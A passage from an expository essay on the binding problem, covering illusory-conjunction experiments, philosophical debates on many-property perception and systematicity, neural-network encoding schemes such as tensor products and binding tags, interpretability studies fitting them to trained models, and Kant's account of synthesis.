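The third display measures how often participants make ordinary mistakes, such as seeing green as red. In the second, they can make those mistakes too, but they can also wrongly join the N to the red of the X. Treisman and Schmidt took the extra 13 percentage points as evidence that participants sometimes did this.

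The first two displays both contain red, green, blue, N, X and S, so they have the same property list, like scenes A and B. Someone who perceived only that list would say yes equally often to both. The participants said yes about twice as often when the red N was there, so they had a good deal of information about how colors and letters were paired, even under conditions designed to disrupt it.

Perhaps participants never saw a false red N, and when unsure just said yes more often if more of the target's properties were somewhere in the display. Treisman and Schmidt ran another experiment partly to address this possibility. They showed five coloured letters and asked whether any two matched in both colour and shape. The number of wrong combinations of colour and shape that would have produced a match predicted the errors, even after accounting for the number of properties the letters shared.

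Prinzmetal found further evidence by having twelve participants look for a plus sign among circles shown for about 80 milliseconds on average. When one circle held a vertical line and another a horizontal line, participants wrongly reported a plus 18.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when both lines had the same orientation. They made more of these errors when the two lines belonged to the same visual group of circles (22 per cent) than to different groups (15 per cent), although the lines were in the same places. Both displays contain the same lines, so counting properties can't explain that difference. Five participants also volunteered that they sometimes saw more than one plus or more than two lines, although the experimenter had told them that no display contained either.

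The role of attention in these errors is less certain than their existence. Navon and Ehrlich pointed out in *Illusory conjunctions* (1995) that when Treisman and Schmidt varied attention, they also varied how long the display lasted, how sure participants were of where to look and how soon they had to report. Any of these could have affected the errors. Whatever their cause, illusory conjunctions show that a person can register the right properties and still assign them to the wrong objects.

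### The many-property problem

Philosophers encountered the same difficulty when trying to explain hallucinations. Someone who hallucinates a red square seems to be aware of something red, but there is no red thing in front of them. *Adverbialism* explains the experience without requiring a red object. It holds that experiencing red is experiencing in a certain way, "redly", just as dancing a waltz is dancing in a certain way, not standing in a relation to an object called a waltz.

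Frank Jackson objected that this view can't handle experiences of several things, an objection known as the *many-property problem*. *The significance of the many property problem* (Crane and Grzankowski, 2022) explains it with a red square and a green circle. According to adverbialism, a person who sees them experiences redly, squarely, greenly and circularly. But so does a person who sees a red circle and a green square. The theory describes two different experiences in the same words, for the same reason that the summing network gives scenes A and B the same vector.

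The adverbialist could fuse the properties and say that the first person experiences "red-squarely". This distinguishes the two experiences, but if "red-squarely" is a single, unstructured way of experiencing, nothing explains why anyone who experiences a red square thereby experiences red. The adverbialist could insist that this is simply a fact about experience, but Crane and Grzankowski find that reply ad hoc.

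A popular alternative to adverbialism is *intentionalism*, on which an experience represents the world as being a certain way. On this view, the first person's experience represents that there is something red and square, and something green and circular. The word "something" assigns red and square to the same thing, which the list of adverbs couldn't do. This view also seems to explain why experiencing a red square involves experiencing red, since "there is something red and square" entails "there is something red".

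Crane and Grzankowski reply that this explains too much. "There is something red" also entails "there is something red and 2 + 2 = 4", but nobody sees the second part. Intentionalists therefore need to say which entailments carry over into experience, and Crane and Grzankowski think intentionalists have no independent way to explain this. They argue that the other leading theories of perception face versions of the same problem, so the many-property problem doesn't refute adverbialism in particular.

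Jackson's two requirements apply directly to neural networks. A good representation has to distinguish a scene with a red square from one with a red circle, and it has to let the network infer "red" from "red square". Some part of the network has to compute that inference, which can't just be taken as a basic fact.

### One feature for every combination

The most obvious solution is to give the network a feature for each combination, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. This is another form of the fusion strategy. Scene A would then activate the features for red squares and blue circles, and scene B would activate those for red circles and blue squares, so the two scenes' sums would differ.

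For scenes A and B, two colours and two shapes make four combinations, so having a feature for each combination takes no more features than the four needed for the separate properties. But the number of combinations grows quickly. If objects vary in colour, shape, size, texture and orientation, with ten values for each, representing the properties separately takes 5 × 10 = 50 features, while representing every combination takes 10⁵, or 100,000. A sixth dimension with ten values would raise these totals to 60 and one million.

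A large network might have room for 100,000 features, since the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had tens of millions of features. But the network also has to learn them, and it can learn a feature for a combination only from examples of that combination. If it had never encountered a small, striped purple triangle, it would have no feature for one, even if it had features for stripes, purple and triangles. People can readily describe unfamiliar objects by their colour, shape and material, as Greff and colleagues point out.

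Features for combinations also don't represent what objects have in common. If the features for red squares, red circles and blue circles are three directions at right angles, then the network represents a red square as no more similar to a red circle than to a blue circle. If the network learns that red squares are hot, it learns nothing about red circles. Greff and colleagues similarly argue that when a network learns separate features for each object, those features lack a common format, which makes the objects difficult to compare.

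One compromise is to keep the 50 property features and add features only for pairs of properties. Five dimensions form ten pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so this takes another 1,000 features. These would distinguish scenes A and B, but not some scenes with more objects. For example, one scene might contain a large red square, a small red circle, a small blue square and a large blue circle, and a second scene might contain the same four objects with large and small swapped. Both scenes contain every pairing of colour with shape, colour with size and shape with size, so the pair features are the same for both.

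None of these schemes can represent two identical objects as separate objects. A feature for red squares is active whether there is one red square or three. Its activation might increase with each additional square, but that would give the network only a count, not a separate record of each square.

Still, a network can reasonably have features for combinations that are few, common and important enough to recognise quickly. A network that reads road signs would benefit from a feature for red octagons, since it will process many stop signs and rarely need the fact that they share their shape with some tables. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may be similar. There is only one such bridge, it comes up often, and the model needs many facts about it that don't follow from its being orange and having two towers. Combination features are a poor general solution because most objects are more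 like a particular red mug on a particular desk, which a network probably has to represent only once.

### Finding, separating and relating objects

Representing scene A requires more than keeping red together with square. Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into three parts, which they call segregation, representation and composition.

*Segregation* is the problem of forming objects out of raw input. A photograph of scene A is a grid of coloured points, and nothing in the grid marks which points belong to the square. Segregation is easy for two simple shapes on a plain background, but Greff and colleagues note that even a tree, a hole or a river is hard to define, and that what counts as an object depends on the task. A bookcase is one object to someone who wants to move it, but a few hundred to someone looking for a novel. They argue that objects vary too much for a network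 to learn segregation from labelled examples alone.

*Representation* is the problem of keeping the objects' properties separate once the network has found the objects. A network could correctly divide the image into a square and a circle, then add up their properties and no longer encode which properties belong to which shape.

*Composition* is the problem of using several objects together. To work out that the red square is to the left of the blue circle, a network must apply "to the left of" to those two objects in that order. It could keep red with square and blue with circle and still get the relation wrong. Ideally, it would also apply the same relation to a cup and a plate without learning it again.

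Greff and colleagues argued that the neural networks of 2020 couldn't bind information flexibly enough to do all this, and that this was why they generalised less well than people. The diagnosis is broad, and networks have changed a lot since. Their division of the problem is useful even if the diagnosis is wrong, because a network can succeed at one part and fail at another. For example, a test of whether a model represents the square as red doesn't show whether it can compare the square with the circle.

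For the representation part, Greff and colleagues require objects to share a common format, so that the network can compare the colour of one with the colour of another. Objects also have to stay separate in a way that doesn't depend on their properties, because otherwise a network couldn't represent a new combination of properties or two things of the same kind. Greff and colleagues mention the fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog. Almost everything visible about him changes, so a reader who tracked him only by his properties would think the prince had left and a frog had arrived.

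## Ways of encoding which properties belong together

Adding property directions together loses the information about which colour belongs to which shape, and using a separate feature for every combination requires too many features. Several schemes avoid both problems by building the representation of a red square from reusable representations of red and square, but each makes the representation larger or less accurate, or needs extra mechanisms.

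### Tensor products

Most of these schemes describe a structure in terms of *roles*, which are places in the structure, and *fillers*, which are the things that occupy them. On a chessboard, each square is a role and the piece on it is the filler. In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), Smolensky proposed that a neural network could represent a role together with its filler by multiplying their vectors. He developed the proposal in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990).

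The *tensor product* of two vectors, written f ⊗ r, is a table of all the products of their entries, with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. To represent a whole structure, the network adds up the tables for all its role-filler pairs:

h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

For scenes A and B, we can treat each shape as a role and its colour as the filler. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). Red and square can have the same vector because colours determine only rows and shapes only columns.

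In scene A, red ⊗ square has a single 1 in the top left cell, and blue ⊗ circle has a single 1 in the bottom right. In scene B, red ⊗ circle has its 1 in the top right and blue ⊗ square has its 1 in the bottom left. The sums are therefore different:

| | Scene A, square column | Scene A, circle column | Scene B, square column | Scene B, circle column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
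| Blue row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find the colour of the square, the network multiplies the table by the vector for square, which means multiplying each row by (1, 0), entry by entry, and adding up the products. In scene A, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is red. In scene B, the same multiplication gives (0, 1), which is blue. This operation is called *unbinding*. Multiplying the columns by the vector for red in the same way gives the shape of the red thing.

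With vectors this simple, the table has one cell for each combination of colour and shape, so it is the same as the object code. The scheme differs from a set of combination features when the vectors have several non-zero entries. A network can then represent a purple triangle it has never encountered, because it already has vectors for purple and triangle and the rule for multiplying them is always the same. If two colours have similar vectors, such as scarlet and crimson, then a scarlet square and a crimson square also have similar vectors.

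The tensor products for a red square and a red circle can have zero similarity, even though both objects are red. The similarity of two tensor products is the similarity of their fillers (here, both red) times the similarity of their roles (square and circle), and the vectors for square and circle are orthogonal in this example. But unbinding each product with its shape vector gives the same vector for red, so whatever the network has learned about red things applies to both.

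Unbinding takes more care when the roles overlap. Suppose the vector for circle is (0.6, 0.8). Scene A's table then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by square gives (1, 0.6), which is red with some blue mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), or red, because this vector's product with square is 1 and its product with circle is 0. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) notes that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

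That condition requires at least as many dimensions as roles, which adds to the main drawback of tensor products, their size. A colour vector and a shape vector with 100 entries each give a table of 10,000 numbers, and multiplying in a texture vector of the same length gives a million. Smolensky noted that the scheme "saturates gracefully", meaning that confusion increases gradually as pairs are added beyond its capacity.

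Shapes also make poor roles when two objects have the same shape. A red square and a blue square add up to (red + blue) ⊗ square, so unbinding the square gives a mixture of colours. An alternative is to let the roles stand for the objects, with a vector o₁ for the first and o₂ for the second. Scene A is then

(red + square) ⊗ o₁ + (blue + circle) ⊗ o₂

Colours and shapes now share a space, so they need different vectors, but unbinding o₁ gives all of the first object's properties. This version also distinguishes the two scenes of large and small shapes that the pair features could not, because it binds each property to an object rather than to another property. It can represent two identical red squares by binding the properties of one to o₁ and those of the other to o₂. However, the numbering is arbitrary, so the same scene has two different tables depending on which object comes first.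 An earlier process must also determine which parts of the input belong to the first object, which is the problem of segregation.

### Role matrices

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey schemes in which each role is a fixed matrix that transforms whatever vector fills it:

h = Σ Rᵢxᵢ

Their example is a duck perched on a capybara. If A is the matrix for the animal on top and B is the matrix for the one underneath, the scene is encoded as A(duck) + B(capybara). Swapping the animals gives A(capybara) + B(duck), which is generally a different vector.

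For our scenes, the matrix for squares could copy a colour into the first two entries of a four-entry vector, and the matrix for circles could copy a colour into the last two. Scene A becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and scene B becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). These vectors are the columns of the tensor product tables laid end to end, so in this case the two schemes are the same.

The result can have the same number of dimensions as the original vectors if the matrices rotate the fillers within one space instead of copying them to separate places. With random rotations in a space of many dimensions, "red, in the role of square" and "red, in the role of circle" are nearly perpendicular directions. The network reads the colour of the square by measuring h along the directions for red, blue and so on in the role of square. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the roles as slots "in superposition" because no particular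 part of the vector belongs to any one of them.

The drawback is crosstalk, as in the superposition hypothesis. A space that held 1,000 property directions has to hold 2,000 for two roles and 10,000 for ten, so the errors grow as structures get longer. But the scheme is natural for transformers, whose attention modules multiply vectors from other positions by learned matrices and add the results to the current vector. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the resemblance is inexact. In particular, the learned matrices are not guaranteed to keep the roles apart as well as random rotations would.

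### Binding without extra size

*Vector-symbolic architectures* are a family of schemes that also keep everything at one fixed length. In a common version, all entries are 1 or −1, and binding two vectors means multiplying their matching entries. For example:

- red = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- blue = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- square = (1, 1, 1, −1)
- circle = (1, 1, −1, 1)

Binding red to square gives (1, 1, −1, 1), and binding blue to circle gives (1, −1, −1, −1), so scene A is their sum, (2, 0, −2, 0). The same procedure gives (2, 0, 2, 0) for scene B. A tensor product of these vectors would have 16 entries, but this scheme keeps only the four on the diagonal of the table.

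To recover the square's colour, the network multiplies the scene by square again. Each entry of square times itself is 1, so this cancels the earlier multiplication. For scene A the result is (2, 0, −2, 0), which doesn't exactly match any colour. But measuring it along red gives 4 and along blue gives 0, so red is the best match. Scene B gives 0 for red and 4 for blue.

The result is inexact because it also contains a leftover, blue × circle × square, which resembles no colour. With random vectors of 10,000 entries and five bound pairs in the sum, the correct colour would give a measurement of about 10,000, and the leftovers would typically add or subtract about 200. With only 100 entries, these figures would be about 100 and 20. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) lists approximate unbinding and a trade-off between capacity and interference as the main limitations of these architectures.

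Multiplying entry by entry also ignores order, so duck × capybara equals capybara × duck. To represent which animal is on top, the network has to shuffle the entries of one vector in a fixed way before multiplying.

### Separate slots and synchrony

A network could also keep each object in its own *slot* instead of adding the objects together. In the summing network, the two scenes become identical only at the addition step, so a network with slots has no binding problem at this stage.

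A fixed number of slots limits how many objects the network can represent. The network also has to put the right properties into each slot, and later steps have to find the slot they need, even though the same object might be in the first slot on one occasion and the second on another. Unless the network applies the same weights to every slot, it has to learn to recognize red separately in each one. Greff and colleagues point out that in an ordinary network, the architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and both are fixed after training, whereas which properties belong together changes with every input.

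A transformer's positions are something like slots, and the network applies the same weights to all of them. But they correspond to words or image patches, not objects. One dog may cover forty patches, and in "the square is red" the words for the colour and the shape are in different positions.

*Synchrony* separates objects by time instead of place, an idea that von der Malsburg's 1981 paper made prominent in neuroscience. In scene A, the neurons for red and square would fire together, alternating with those for blue and circle. In scene B, the neurons for red would fire with those for circle. Each neuron is equally active in both scenes, so averaging activity over time would hide the difference, but a downstream neuron that responds only to simultaneous input could detect it.

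Synchrony needs no additional neurons for combinations, and it can group any set of properties, including sets the network has never encountered. However, if there are too many groups, their firing begins to overlap. Each grouping also lasts only as long as the firing does, so long-term memory would need another scheme. A standard transformer has no firing times, so it would need some substitute, such as an extra number that records each unit's phase.

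### Why added tags need separate positions

A *binding tag* is a vector that the network assigns to an object and adds to the representation of each of that object's properties. This seems to require the fewest resources of any option. With tags t₁ and t₂ for the two objects, scene A is represented by red + t₁, square + t₁, blue + t₂ and circle + t₂, and scene B by red + t₁, circle + t₁, blue + t₂ and square + t₂.

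Now suppose that the network adds all four vectors into one. Both scenes give

red + blue + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂

The tags have made no difference. The same is true of any number of properties and objects. If property xᵢ carries the tag of object g(i), and object k has nₖ properties, then

Σ (xᵢ + t_g(i)) = Σ xᵢ + Σ nₖtₖ

The right-hand side records which properties are present and how many carry each tag, but not which properties carry which tag. Multiplication preserves this information, so if each property is combined with its object vector by a tensor product, the pairings can still be recovered after the products are summed.

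The sums for scenes A and B do generally differ, however, if the network squares each entry of each tagged vector before adding the vectors up. Since (x + t)² = x² + 2xt + t², squaring produces a middle term that multiplies the property by its tag, and the sums differ only because of this multiplication. Other nonlinear steps can have a similar effect.

Without such a step, tags work only if the tagged vectors stay in separate positions. Even then, no single position shows which properties belong together. The vector red + t₁ appears in both scenes, so a probe on that position alone could not determine whether the red thing was a square or a circle. The scenes differ because red shares its tag with square in one and with circle in the other. Swapping t₁ and t₂ everywhere would not change either scene's meaning.

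A later step has to compare positions to use the tags, and the attention modules in a transformer are well suited to this. At each position, an attention module computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* from the activation vector. It compares the query with the keys at other positions and copies mainly the values whose keys match best. To find the square's colour in scene A, the module could take t₁ from the position that contains square and use it as a query. If the tags have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to all the properties, the dot product of t₁ with red + t₁ is 1 and with blue + t₂ is 0, so the module copies red. In scene B, the square has the tag t₂, so the same steps retrieve blue.

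The binding of red and square therefore consists of the tag, the separate positions, and the comparison between them. If two positions share a tag, a researcher can decode the pairing, but the network represents it only if some later step uses the match. Tags also complicate the search for features. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that because tags encode information by reference, they could produce "features" that can't be interpreted in terms of the network's inputs or outputs.

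Dhayalkar goes further and interprets attention in general as approximate unbinding, where queries are cues for roles, keys are stored roles and values are fillers. The proposal is conceptual, and he notes that real attention often fits it imperfectly because heads serve several functions at once and their roles interfere with one another.

### Tensor products fitted to trained networks

Nobody builds tensor products into ordinary language models, but training might produce something close to them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by fitting a formula to the vectors of trained networks:

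W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

They chose the roles and fillers for each input by hand. Training then found the filler vectors, role vectors, matrix W and constant b that best approximated the network's own vectors. To evaluate a fit, they replaced the network's vectors with the fitted ones and checked whether the output was still correct.

They started with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the substitution gave the correct output at least 97 per cent of the time on average for every combination of task and architecture. A formula that gave every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, did poorly. But when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant, the plain sum fitted well. So the method doesn't find positional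 structure in every network, whatever its task.

McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the part of the input that varied. When they used roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

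They also used the fits to edit the model's vectors. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the fitted vectors for "polite" as an adjective on the object and added those for "polite" as an adjective on the subject. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the output changed as intended about 90 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers edited only the vectors at the word's own position, changing the word still mostly worked, but changing its role was much less successful. The information about structure therefore seems to be spread over several positions.

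A model that had an unrelated direction for every pair of word and role might pass many of these tests. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairs, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the directions were unrelated, the formula could match the left-out words to the left-out roles only by chance, and with three of each it would be right one time in six. The fits did considerably better than this for nearly all the networks and tasks, although not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This is the best evidence in the study that the networks combine words and roles systematically.

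Zhang and McCoy fitted the same formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The fits accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but the lower bound was only 60 per cent for language models' vectors at the full stop. From each fit, they also constructed probes for the subject, verb and object that largely matched the accuracy of probes trained in the usual way. The probes for subject and object used the same vectors for "actor" and "chef", so the two roles appear to share a format. All the sentences had the same structure, so the study doesn't show how far this extends to other structures.

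*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about the network that plays Othello. Earlier probes used 192 separate directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (empty, the current player's or the opponent's). The paper replaces them with a tensor product probe, which treats squares as roles and states as fillers. Both were 99 per cent accurate, but the new probe had under 60 per cent as many parameters. Compressing the 192 directions to the same number of parameters by a generic method gave only 85 per cent accuracy.

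A tensor product probe's accuracy alone can't establish that the network shares vectors between squares. When Lee and colleagues made artificial data in which every combination of square and state had its own random vector, the probe was 99 per cent accurate on that too. But the vectors it learned were different. On the real network, about 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, far more than on the artificial data. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that the network itself represents the board as a tensor product.

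The evidence from language models has similar limits. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that all the major vector-symbolic schemes are special cases of their formula. Role matrices are also a special case, since W can hold one matrix for each role. Multiplying entry by entry is the case in which W keeps only the diagonal of the table. A good fit therefore supports the whole family of schemes, but doesn't show which one the network uses or how it computes its vectors.

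The fit may also contain more information than the network does, because the researchers give it the correct words and roles. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector at the full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder was right 71 per cent of the time on the model's own vectors and 96 per cent on the fitted ones. They take this as a sign that the model has a noisy version of a cleaner symbolic structure. This is plausible, since the decoder was trained only on the model's own vectors and must have learned the structure from them. But it also means the fit describes an idealised version of what the model represents.

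### Whether the parts are really there

If a network uses tensor products, red and square may really be parts of its representation of a red square, or they may exist only in the researcher's analysis. Philosophers argued over this question long before there were language models to test.

The dispute began with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988), which argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The classical explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and these two thoughts have the same parts in different places. Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma for neural network theorists, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* summarises. If the network's representations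 have no structure, the theory can't explain much of cognition. If they do have structure, the network merely implements a classical symbol system and adds nothing new to the explanation of thinking.

Smolensky replied that tensor products offer a third option. The vector for a whole thought is a sum of vectors for its parts. Unbinding lets a process respond to those parts, though they aren't laid out one after another like the words of a sentence. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, people who reply this way claim that models that are supposed to be non-classical have a syntax for combining representations and processes sensitive to that syntax.

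In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argue that the parts of a tensor product cannot have any causal effect. Writing "John loves the girl" involves writing "John". But when a network produces a tensor product, only the activities of its units are physically present, and these correspond to the total. If a bank balance of £7 came from deposits of £3 and £4, the account doesn't contain a separate £3 and £4, and nothing the bank does next can depend on them. On their view, the network's behaviour likewise depends on the total activity and never on the parts that a theorist finds in it.

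In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways a representation can have parts. In *concatenative* composition, the whole contains its parts, as a printed sentence contains words. In *functional* composition, the whole need not contain its parts, but there are reliable procedures for building it from them and for getting them back. For example, we can encode the pair (3, 1) as 2³ × 3¹ = 24 and the pair (1, 3) as 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Neither 24 nor 54 contains the original numbers, but dividing repeatedly by 2 and 3 recovers them. Tensor products are compositional in the functional sense.

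Fodor and McLaughlin's objection therefore depends on the premise that only concatenated parts can be causes. They are right that a tensor product doesn't have concatenated parts, except in special cases such as our simple tables, where each object has its own cell. But the premise is doubtful. An aeroplane flying north-east has a single motion, yet the northward component of its velocity determines when it crosses a border that runs from east to west. A velocity, like an activation vector, can be divided into components in endlessly many ways. The direction of the border makes one division relevant to when the plane crosses, and the weights of later layers can do the same for an activation vector. If those layers unbind the colour of the square, what happens next depends on that colour, whether or not it is stored separately. The bank balance is different because no procedure can recover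 the £3 and £4 from it.

The editing experiments support this reply. McCoy and colleagues used the description in terms of roles and fillers to choose each edit and predict what the model would do afterwards, and their predictions were right about nine times in ten. They relied on this description even though each edit changed every number in the vectors it touched, and so could be described as changing only the total. They conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, a position Smolensky has defended since 1988.

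Functional composition therefore seems to be enough for a network to represent one thing as both red and square, provided the network itself carries out the unbinding or something equivalent. If only a researcher can recover red from the vector, then red is merely decodable.

Fodor and McLaughlin's other argument against Smolensky is harder to dismiss. According to Hadley, a computer scientist, it rests on a principle of nomological necessity, which requires a theory to explain why systematicity follows from the laws that govern a system, not merely show that the system could be systematic. For example, a network that can use tensor products to represent John loving the girl might have no vector for John as the one who is loved. Hadley adds that if this analysis is correct, it is doubtful that any existing neural network model would do better. The debate stayed deadlocked for years. *On being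 systematically connectionist* reported that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that Smolensky's solution "still" didn't work.

The demand for necessity is also a problem for classical theories. A symbol system could have a rule that allowed "John" only as a subject, so having parts doesn't guarantee systematicity either. Both sides need to add that the same fillers can occupy different roles, and whether a trained network meets this condition depends on its architecture and training.

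Networks don't always generalize to new combinations of word and role. McCoy and colleagues discuss experiments by Kim and Linzen in which networks learned to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic representations only for the combinations it has encountered in training. Their own test can't rule this out, because they withheld pairs when fitting the formula, not when training the network.

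## Kant's argument that representing an object requires synthesis

Tensor products, tags and slots can all bind the features red and square. They don't explain why the combination would represent an object, which stays red in bad light and might turn out not to be square. Immanuel Kant thought this needed a separate explanation. He argued that separate impressions represent an object only when the person who has them combines them according to a rule. He called this combining *synthesis*.

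Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason*, gave the argument in a chapter called the Transcendental Deduction, which he published in 1781 and rewrote for the second edition of 1787. In outline:

1. The senses supply many separate impressions.
2. They do not supply the combination of those impressions.
3. To represent an object is to unite many impressions under the concept of that object.
4. Only a single subject who has all the impressions can unite them, and the concept is the rule for doing it.
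5. So representing an object requires a single subject to combine impressions according to a rule.

Step 2, Kant's claim that combination "can never come to us through the senses", is the surprising one, because red and square seem to arrive together, from the same place. A Kantian can reply that having two impressions together is different from representing them as together. "Red here" and "square here" remain two impressions until something compares the two places. Similarly, matching binding tags have no effect until a later operation compares them.

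Step 3 depends on Kant's definition of an object as "that in the concept of which the manifold of a given intuition is united." The *manifold* is the many impressions. Leech (2016) explains in *The Mereology of Representation* that an *intuition* is a representation that is singular and relates to its object immediately. A concept is general and relates to objects through a characteristic that several of them can share. Kant uses "object" broadly, so that even a line drawn in space counts as one.

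### One bus and three syntheses

Imagine someone walking past a parked bus that is too long to see in one glance. She sees the front, then a row of windows, then the rear. In the first edition's version of the argument, which is part of the *Analytic of Concepts*, Kant describes three syntheses that she has to perform:

- **Apprehension.** She runs through the glimpses and holds them together as several glimpses.
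- **Reproduction.** She keeps the front in mind while she looks at the rear. Kant's own example is drawing a line in thought. Anyone who forgot the earlier parts while adding the later ones would never represent a whole line.
- **Recognition.** She takes what she now remembers to be the same as what she saw a moment ago, and brings all of it under a concept, in this case *bus*. The concept is a rule for what has to fit together. If the rear drives off and leaves the front behind, she was wrong to think she was looking at one bus.

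If three people had each seen one part of the bus and never spoken to each other, the same glimpses would have occurred, but nobody would have put them together. One subject has to have them all. Kant calls this requirement the *unity of apperception* and writes, "It must be possible for the 'I think' to accompany all my representations." The woman's glimpses have to be related in a way that would let her recognise all of them as hers, even if she isn't thinking about herself as she passes the bus.

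Kant also held that twelve very general concepts, the *categories*, govern all such combining. The best known are substance and cause. Logically, either "body" or "divisible" can be the subject of a judgement: we can say "All bodies are divisible" or "Something divisible is a body". The category of substance determines that the body is the subject, the thing that has the property, and never merely a predicate. This distinction between a thing and its properties resembles the one between names and predicates.

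Critics often complain that the Deduction fails to show that the categories apply to the particular things around us. In *Kant's Transcendental Deduction of the Categories*, Westphal replies that Kant leaves that task to a later chapter. On his reading, the Deduction aims to show only that a human being couldn't even think "I think …" without using the categories. He also argues that the Deduction works without transcendental idealism, Kant's doctrine that we know things only as they appear to us.

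In a note in the second edition that bears directly on features, Kant says that when we think of red in general, we think of it as a characteristic that something can have along with others. So we can't represent red as a general property unless we can already represent possible things that are both red and something else, such as square.

Interpretability researchers usually work in the opposite order, starting with features for properties and then asking how the network binds them. If Kant is right, a direction that is active for red things but that the network can't combine with anything else doesn't represent red as a property. The argument from generality allows features to represent properties but not objects, whereas on Kant's view a network can't have one ability without the other. A defender of simple features could reply that Kant's note is about thinking of red *as* something general,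 and that a state might represent red without representing its generality.

### Why Kant's question is not the binding problem

The binding problem is about which properties go together, whereas Kant asks what makes their combination about something that could be other than it seems. He illustrates the difference with weight. Someone who has only associated two impressions can say, "If I support a body, I feel an impression of weight." Someone who makes a judgement can say that the body is heavy. Both sentences pair a body with weight, but the person making the judgement also claims that the two belong together in the object, "no matter what the state of the subject may be".

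Suppose the bus is red but looks brown under an orange street lamp. The woman's experience combines brown with the shape of a bus, without any binding error. She can still think the bus is really red, because she treats the brown as the way a red thing looks in that light. A network could have all the binding information about its input and still have no way to distinguish how the bus looks from how it is.

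Association does matter to Kant. *Analytic of Concepts* points out that if cinnabar, a heavy red mineral, were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes light and sometimes heavy, nobody's imagination would come to associate red with heavy. A network trained to predict its input learns from this sort of regularity. But people's associations depend on their history, and one word can suggest different things to different people, whereas the judgement that cinnabar is heavy is supposed to hold for everyone.

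Informational and teleological theories of content also explain error, but they place the standard of correctness outside the subject's thinking. If a feature has the function of tracking the Golden Gate Bridge, its response to a replica is a mistake even if the network could never detect the error. Kant looks for the standard in how the subject's representations fit together. The approaches are compatible, but a network might satisfy only one of them.

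The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* quotes a passage that similarly distinguishes sensations, which are merely changes in the subject's state, from intuitions and concepts, which relate to objects. An active feature is a change in the network's state. Showing that this change reliably occurs when something red is present doesn't yet show that it relates to an object.

### Whether perception already needs concepts

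Interpreters disagree about whether Kant thought that merely perceiving a bus requires concepts. In *Kant as Both Conceptualist and Nonconceptualist*, Golob (2016) defines *nonconceptualism* as the view that a subject with no conceptual capacities can have intuitions of particular things in space and time, and *conceptualism* as the view that this is impossible.

Conceptualists can cite the second edition, where Kant says that all combination is an act of the understanding, the faculty of concepts. Nonconceptualists can reply with his remark that "appearances can certainly be given in intuition independently of functions of the understanding." A conceptualist might answer that Kant is raising a difficulty there that he means the Deduction to remove.

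Kant's unclear wording prolongs the dispute. Richard Aquila's *Matter in Mind* traces much of the obscurity to Kant's failure to make clear whether imagination, understanding or both carry out the synthesis. *Kant's Threefold Synthesis on a Moderately Conceptualist Interpretation* (Schulting 2017) discusses Stefanie Grüne's proposal that apprehension and reproduction follow rules separate from those of the understanding. Imagination could then do a good deal of combining before any concept was involved.

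Golob proposes a compromise based on what Kant says about animals. Kant denied that animals have concepts, but he credited an ox with an intuition of its stall, and said that animals are acquainted with objects and can represent sameness and difference. Golob concludes that Kant was a nonconceptualist, but that in normal human adults the categories always shape intuition too. He also thinks that a momentary view of a man standing in a field is not a product of synthesis, and that synthesis makes us conscious of the man's parts, such as his eyes and nose. If he is right, step 5 is too strong as a claim about all perception of objects.

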